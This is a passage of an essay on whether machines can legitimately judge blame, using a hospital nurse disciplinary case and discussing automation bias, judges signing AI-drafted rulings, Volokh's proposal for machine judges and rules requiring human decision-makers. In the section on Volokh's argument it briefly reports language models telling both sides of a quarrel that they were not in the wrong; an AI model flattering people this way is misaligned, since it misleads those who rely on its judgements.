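Even if 80 per cent of the hospital's nurses said in a survey that they would accept the program's findings, that wouldn't give the hospital a right to use it. In the experiments, people gave higher ratings to decisions accompanied by an empty statement or a token review. The hospital could add both without making any finding more accurate or easier to challenge.

The nurses' acceptance would mean more if they still accepted the system after learning how it worked and how closely the manager checked its findings. It would also matter which nurses accepted it. In the 2026 experiments, adding a human reviewer fully closed the gap among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. If permanent staff trust the system and agency nurses don't, a high average rating doesn't address an agency nurse's complaint that it is biased against her.

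People can also reject a fair procedure. If nurses distrusted a careful panel because its chairman was foreign, their distrust would not make the panel unfair.

Acceptance still matters in practice. *Fair governance with humans and machines* cites research finding that people's views of a procedure's fairness affect whether they regard government actions as legitimate and whether they obey the law. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia add that ordinary people's sense of fairness may deserve some weight in itself, without being decisive. That seems right, especially when complaints point to a real defect, such as the lack of a hearing. But "perceived legitimacy" in this research means that people believe an authority has the right to decide, and they may be mistaken.

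Acceptance also matters when a judgement is meant to make someone answer for a wrong. A parking fine can serve its purpose even if the driver despises the machine that issued it, but a condemnation, as Duff describes it, is also meant to win the nurse's agreement. If she sees the program's verdict as just another output to get past, she may serve her suspension without answering for the skipped check.

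But an offender doesn't make his trial illegitimate by sneering at a competent court, as long as he had a fair chance to answer the charges. Similarly, the nurse's refusal to take the program seriously counts against the program only if she has a good reason, for example that nothing she says could change the verdict. A survey can measure how many nurses would refuse, but it can't establish whether they would be right to refuse.

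A nurse can also take a program's judgment too seriously. If it blames her for skipping a check that she had done, and she apologises to the patient and lies awake for weeks, her acceptance makes the injustice worse.

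## Can a court or agency judge through a machine?

The hospital might tell the nurse that it doesn't matter whether she respects the program, because the finding is the hospital's own. Bodies with authority to decide often delegate it. Officials sign letters in a minister's name, and a hospital board lets a disciplinary panel hear cases for it. If the board can delegate its authority to a panel, perhaps it can also delegate it to a program. If the nurse then asked, "Who are you to blame me?", the answer would be her employer.

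This would also avoid the question of whether a machine can assert anything, since Sparrow and Flenady allow a machine's outputs to justify beliefs when people accept responsibility for those outputs. But people can accept responsibility for a verdict without having reached it themselves. If the hospital signed whatever a fortune-teller wrote, it would have to answer for the letters, but nobody there would have considered whether the nurse was to blame.

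How much people still have to consider depends on how they use the machine:

| Use of the machine | Example | Who decides whether an excuse is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | A speed camera applies a fixed limit | Whoever wrote the rule, in advance |
| Adviser | A program drafts a finding and a panel adopts it | The panel, if it really considers the draft |
| Decider | A program issues findings that nobody reviews | The program |

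### Instruments

When a speed camera records a car doing 47 miles per hour in a 30 zone, it provides only a measurement, which an engineer can check with another device. People had already set the limit and the penalty, and decided that being late for work would not be an excuse. In England, the driver can refuse the fixed penalty and have a court decide the case. If she was speeding to escape an attacker, a magistrate can hear that defence there.

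German administrative law similarly lets an agency leave a decision entirely to a machine only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or evaluative judgement. Most findings of blame would fail the second condition, because somebody has to evaluate the person's excuse.

Michigan's fraud program treated a late questionnaire as fraud, which the law did not, so it wasn't just an instrument, although its fixed rules made it look like one. A legislature could make returning the form late an offence, and a machine could then enforce that. An agency can't create the offence through software settings, just as the Australian government couldn't change the law on income by averaging it in Robodebt.

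The hospital could adopt its own fixed rule, such as requiring any nurse who skips the second check without recording an emergency to take a refresher course. A program could apply that rule. But the hospital couldn't then treat the fact that a nurse was sent on the course as proof that she was at fault, since nobody would have asked why she skipped the check.

### When a signature makes a judgement someone's own

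Lord Justice Birss, a British appeal judge, put ChatGPT's words in a judgment and gave a good defence of doing so. According to *The “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026), he had asked for a summary of an area of law and was about to write a similar paragraph himself, so he already knew the answer and could compare the draft with his own view. The American judge Kevin Newsom has gone further by asking language models what key terms mean, but he did so in the text of at least two opinions, where the parties and other judges can criticise it.

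The judge's role shrinks as the program does more of the work. *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) imagines an AI version of the staff attorneys who draft opinions for American judges. In the simpler version, the judge chooses the result and the main reasons, and the program writes them up. In a more ambitious version, the program proposes the result. It could write an opinion for each possible outcome and let the judge choose, or estimate which opinion is most likely to persuade her and give her only that one.

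The last version, which Volokh presents as an improvement, deprives the judge of an opposing draft that he needs. If the chairman of the nurse's panel reads one draft that blames her and another that excuses her, he has to decide between them. With only the draft that blames her, he may never think of the best argument for excusing her.

The chairman's signature seems to make the judgement his own if he has considered the nurse's answer to the charge, was free to reject the draft, and would have rejected it had it been wrong. It is hard to tell whether he meets the last condition. Suppose a program produces batches of 100 drafts, with five badly mistaken drafts in each. One manager studies them and rejects those five. Another rejects five at random, and on average catches only one mistaken draft in every four batches. Both approve 95 per cent, so their approval rates don't show which of them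 is judging.

The hospital could test how well managers check drafts by including some with deliberate flaws, such as one that ignores a logged emergency, and counting how many each manager catches. It would have to withdraw the flawed drafts before they reached any nurses.

Such a test is worth running because the automation bias that worried Citron has long been documented outside the courts. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. These participants missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its bad advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring part of the task.

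People's attention to rare errors tends to fade with time, particularly if they have other work to do while they watch, as a judge with a full list of cases does. People also find it hard to notice a machine's mistakes in tasks they do badly themselves, which are often the tasks they most want to give it. A chairman who has spent five years only editing a machine's drafts may be worse at weighing an excuse than he was at the start, although the evidence on fading skills comes mostly from pilots, drivers and doctors.

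Judges don't defer to every tool. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia often departed from the state's risk scores at sentencing, for example by treating young defendants more leniently than the scores suggested. Human decision-makers are supposed to do this, since a higher risk doesn't mean greater blame. But the judges still had to decide what followed from a score, whereas a finished draft already contains the reasoning, so it probably takes more effort to reject.

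### Errors that judges signed

In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Wingate's order named parties who were not in the case and misquoted the state law at issue. Both judges later told a senator that staff had used AI in drafting. In one case an intern had used ChatGPT, and in the other a law clerk had used Perplexity. The judges said the drafts had gone out without their chambers' usual checks.

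That summer an appeals court in Georgia threw out an order in a divorce case because it relied on court decisions that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it. The appeals court suspected that AI had invented the decisions. Judges were signing orders drafted by the winning side's lawyers long before chatbots existed, but AI has made the practice riskier.

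Lawyers caught these errors because anyone can look up a quotation or a list of parties, but that kind of check wouldn't reveal that a draft gives too little weight to an excuse such as a misleading label. The known cases are therefore little evidence of how often judges have signed drafts that misjudge an excuse, and a court that checks every citation could still adopt one.

An unreliable human check may be worse than none. Courts may test a tool less thoroughly if they expect the judge to catch its mistakes. When she misses one, she takes the blame for an error she was badly placed to notice, while the parties believe that somebody has protected them. A court that openly let a machine decide would at least have to show that the machine was good enough to work alone.

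This is a strong argument against token review, but a court has better options than handing over the whole decision. It could give the program separate tasks whose results people can check, such as transcribing the hearing or listing every document that mentions the alarm. Or the panel could write down its provisional finding before opening the program's draft. If the two differed, the panel would have to work out why, and could still discover something it had missed. The hospital would save less time this way, but some of the time it wanted to save is needed for judging.

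### A judge accused of delegating everything

A US federal court recently considered a lawsuit by T. Matthew Phillips against Mari Parlade, a Nevada state judge. Phillips alleged that she had relied wholly on AI to rule in his case, "without any discretionary human thought". Judges have absolute immunity from civil lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. Phillips argued that a ruling without human thought was not a judicial act, and that Parlade had acted in the clear absence of jurisdiction by delegating all of her decision-making.

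The court dismissed the case on 12 August 2026, holding that judicial immunity applied because issuing a ruling is plainly a normal judicial function. It considered four questions, none of which concerns how the judge reached her decision: whether the act was a normal judicial function, whether it took place in her chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before her, and whether it arose from dealings with her in her official capacity.

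Nobody has shown that Parlade used AI. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was “Wholly” Made by AI*, points out that no fact in the decision supports the claim that she relied on it wholly or at all. The legal argument was also weak, and the court noted that Phillips had cited no authority on jurisdiction. Yona explains in *No Can Sue* that Phillips, a lawyer licensed in California, represented himself in a dispute that began with motions in a family court.

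The ruling prevents a losing party from suing a judge for letting a machine decide, but it doesn't make the practice legitimate. In Reason's *Judge's Allegedly “Relying Wholly” on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026), Volokh notes that litigants can still raise the objection in a state appeal or in disciplinary proceedings. This fits the history of the immunity in England, where a losing party once had to ask for the judgment to be annulled and the judge fined. Judges gained their protection gradually, after appeals offered another remedy.

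But an appeal is a poor remedy for this complaint. Appeal courts mostly ask whether a ruling was right and whether the judge gave adequate reasons. If a program produced a correct ruling with good reasons, an appeal court might uphold it even though no judge had considered the case. A disciplinary body could punish the judge for that, but still no judge would have considered the litigant's arguments.

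In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court considered a template-generated letter in which the tax office seemed to accept a lump sum from a taxpayer and waive further interest. Two of the three judges held that the office had made no such decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching it.

The two rulings concern different legal questions, so they don't conflict. But together they suggest a danger that an agency could unfairly disown an automated letter in someone's favour because nobody had thought about it, while enforcing an automated finding against them that nobody had thought about either.

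### Promoting the adviser

Volokh thinks that an AI adviser could eventually earn the power to decide. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We should assess whether something can do a job by what it produces and not by how it produces it.
2. Experts can compare judicial opinions without knowing whether a person or a program wrote them.
3. If an opinion persuades the experts, they have concluded that its result is correct.
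4. A program whose opinions persuade them at least as often as the average human judge's is therefore at least as good at judging.
5. If it is also secure against hacking and similar attacks, we should be willing to let it decide.

In "Chief Justice Robots", Eugene Volokh proposes a competition named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and perhaps ten average judges would each write opinions in ten cases, and a panel, possibly of retired judges, would assess the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program would only have to match the average judge, because that is who it would replace.

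Volokh compares the last step to promotion in a law firm. Partners check a junior lawyer's drafts until they trust her judgement in general, then make her a partner and stop checking. If human judges almost never need to correct a program's drafts, he sees little reason to keep the judges as editors, especially since their edits could reintroduce prejudice. For example, a chairman who disliked the nurse's accent could overrule a draft that had correctly excused her.

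Volokh's proposal for machine judges includes safeguards. He expects the machines to give written reasons for their decisions, because they have no personal character that people could rely on. He would separately test their ability to find facts, using cases in which the testers know what happened. He also thinks that most machine judges in the United States would require a constitutional amendment.

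Volokh's third step is the weakest. He recognises that we can admire an argument without being persuaded by it, so he counts only opinions that persuade the panel. But in a close case, two opposite opinions might each persuade a panel that read only one of them. If this is true of 30 cases in 100, the program could blame agency nurses and excuse permanent ones in those cases without losing a point. Language models have already shown some of this ability by telling both sides of the same quarrel that they were not in the wrong.

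Even experienced judges would have trouble detecting an omitted fact from the opinions alone. If a draft never mentions that the pump's alarm was known to misfire, a retired judge on the panel wouldn't know that anything was missing. The panel would need the whole file and the best opinion for the other side. The separate tests for prejudice that Volokh proposes would also help, but a machine would then have to do more than persuade a panel.

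Volokh might say that human judges face the same problem and that he asks only for equality. That is fair as a comparison of quality, but the fifth step is about the power to decide cases. A retired judge may write better opinions than the judge hearing a case, yet she can't decide it because nobody has appointed her. By requiring a constitutional amendment, Volokh in effect accepts that quality isn't enough and that the public has to authorise the new judge. This leaves open whether there are some judgements that the public should never authorise a machine to make.

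### Judges who could be defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that the people who judge in a democracy should be liable to be judged in turn. A juror who convicts a driver of negligence may drive home that evening and could one day be the defendant. This gives her a sense that she could have been in the driver's place, and it makes the verdict part of how citizens govern themselves. A machine does not face that risk, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants.

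In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez say role-reversibility would give us a reason to keep some judgements human even if machines became better in every utilitarian respect. This answers Volokh directly, because a program could win every opinion-writing competition and still have nothing at stake in how courts treat defendants.

The ideal is easier to apply to juries than to other judges. On the nurse's panel, another nurse could easily face the same charge, while a surgeon could face only a similar one. A well-paid judge who hears benefit fraud cases will probably never claim the benefit. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could say that such judges are still subject to the law in general. But if that is enough to meet the ideal, meeting it doesn't guarantee much fellow feeling with the defendant.

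People who use a machine to judge others can also be subject to its judgements. Legislators who approve speed cameras drive past them, so the cameras come close to satisfying the ideal even though a camera can't be fined. The hospital could likewise require its managers to submit their own purchasing mistakes to the program that judges the nurses, which would give them a reason to make it fair. No one who shared the nurse's vulnerability would be weighing her excuse, but the requirement might still achieve much of what the ideal is for.

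Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) makes a similar reply in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He argues that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, and that a system of machine judges might achieve those ends without it. Role-reversibility could then be necessary for human judges but not for machines. He therefore does not rely on the role-reversibility objection, although he thinks machines would fail as judges because they lack a rationale.

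In a later article, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle.

Mercy is different from accepting an excuse. If the panel decides that exhaustion reduced the nurse's fault, it is giving her what she deserves. It shows her mercy if it decides that she deserves a suspension and spares her anyway. A system programmed to reduce every tenth penalty would be running a lottery, not showing mercy. Programming it to reduce penalties for people who had recently lost a relative would not make it merciful either, because a nurse who met that condition could demand the reduction as her due.

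This distinction supports keeping a person who can show mercy, but that person needn't decide whether the nurse was at fault. Heads of state pardon people whom courts have convicted, and a hospital director could have a similar power to cancel penalties. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would probably object that mercy after the verdict comes too late, because they want the person who judges to feel that she might have been the one on trial. Evidence could partly settle whether that feeling makes findings of fault fairer or only kinder to people who resemble the judge.

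### Whether anyone has a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq considers several justifications for a general right to have a human decide, including the accuracy of decisions across a population, people's interests in taking part and receiving reasons, and the demand that the state treat them as individuals. He concludes that none of them supports such a right. He thinks the limits on machine decisions come from what predictive tools can technically do, and that within those limits people are usually better off with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

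Calibration is a demanding standard for predictions. If a bail program gives each of 100 defendants a 30 per cent chance of missing their trial, about 30 of them should miss it. A defendant who can enforce that standard may well be better protected than one whose only right is to a hearing before a tired magistrate.

But the standard doesn't work for blame, because nobody can check a finding of fault by waiting to see what happens. So Huq's alternative gives the nurse little protection. This isn't necessarily an objection to Huq, who limits machine decisions to what predictive tools can do. Findings of blame may fall outside those limits.

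His doubts are still a good objection to requiring human decisions everywhere. A right to have a person calculate one's tax would do little good. The case for a human decision is stronger when the decision condemns someone, because she can then demand that the person who rejected her excuse justify doing so. A court that could offer only a calibration report would not be holding the kind of trial Duff describes, in which a community calls one of its members to answer.

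In *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (2022), Christoph Winter compares machines with human judges on equal treatment, transparency and judicial independence. He is fairly optimistic about equal treatment, and he thinks machines could even make some things more transparent by forcing governments to face the trade-offs between possible policies. He is much less sure how to protect judicial independence if power moves from human judges to advanced AI.

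A government that wants harsher verdicts from 500 judges has to appoint, pressure or replace many of them, and some will complain in public. If all 500 courts use one program, the government may need to influence only the team that writes the next update. The hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the manager who bought the misleading vials also manages the contract with the software company, she could ask for a version that gives labels less weight, and no panel member would have to agree.

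A legislature could reduce the danger of interference by giving the courts control of the program, publishing every change and testing each version on decided cases. These measures would make interference easier to detect. But someone would still have to be willing to object, and human judges have tenure and protected salaries so that they can object without risking their jobs or pay.

### Rules that require a human judge

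Current rules mostly allow machines to advise judges but not to replace them. The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. According to the Act's preamble, AI can support judges, but final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". The preamble is not binding by itself, and the Act's list of prohibited practices doesn't include machine judges, so the duties on high-risk systems provide firmer protection. One duty is to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. The Digital Omnibus delayed the duties until December 2027.

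UNESCO's December 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals treat AI as an aid to human judges. The UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers has called for people to have access to a human judge.

In India, the High Court of Kerala adopted a stricter policy for its district courts in July 2025. The policy forbids them to use AI to reach findings or judgments. Courts must record each permitted use and how someone verified the result.

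The duty to keep records may prove more useful than the ban. A judge who signs drafts without reading them would satisfy a rule that only requires a human judge. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in SCHUFA, under which a bank clerk who always followed the credit score would have counted as enough human involvement. Good records would let an appeal court or a disciplinary body see whether the judge had decided anything.

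It also matters whether a human judge considers the case before or after the finding. A right of access to a human judge might let a program decide every case first, with a judge available to anyone who asks. That would be reasonable for parking fines, but for findings of blame it relies too heavily on people coming forward, and most of those wrongly accused in Michigan never did. If a person has to consider the excuse before the agency accuses anyone, the protection also covers people who never open the agency's letter.

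### Arbitration by consent

In arbitration, a private alternative to court, the parties agree to accept the decision of someone they have chosen. Two companies that want a program to settle their disputes can give it authority by agreeing to accept its decisions. They can do this without believing that the program has any standing to judge, just as people can agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin.

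Volokh thinks arbitration is a good place to test machine judges, because businesses may care more about speed and cost than about human empathy. He suggests that a consumer group and a business group could agree on test cases and acceptable results, and approve a program if it reached them. This is a better test than persuading a panel, since each side would look for bias against itself. It would also work well for narrow disputes, such as which documents one party must show the other before a hearing.

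Arbitration bodies have begun using AI cautiously. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing, and a human arbitrator reviews its work before issuing the award. The parties' consent to a machine arbitrator may not be enough everywhere, since French law allows only a natural person to arbitrate domestic cases.

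Consent counts for less when one side has little choice. The nurse's employment contract might send disciplinary disputes to a program the hospital has selected. If every hospital in the area used the same clause, she would have had to accept it to work there as a nurse, so her signature would be weak evidence that she thought it fair. Her agreement would be much better evidence if she gave it after the dispute arose and could realistically have chosen a human panel instead.

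Consent also binds only the people who give it, and the patient hasn't agreed to let a program decide whether the nurse wronged him. The nurse and a prosecutor couldn't privately agree to send a charge of criminal negligence to arbitration either, because on Duff's account a crime is the business of all citizens.

Most commercial disputes avoid these problems because they require little judgement of blame. A builder who delivers a leaking roof has usually broken the contract even if he did his best, so an arbitrator can order him to pay without deciding whether he deserves blame. But suppose the customer claims that the builder knew about the leak and lied. The arbitrator must then decide what the builder knew and whether he meant to deceive, and a finding of fraud could drive away his other customers. By signing the contract, the builder agreed to let a program decide who should pay for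 the roof, which is very different from agreeing to let it decide whether he lied.
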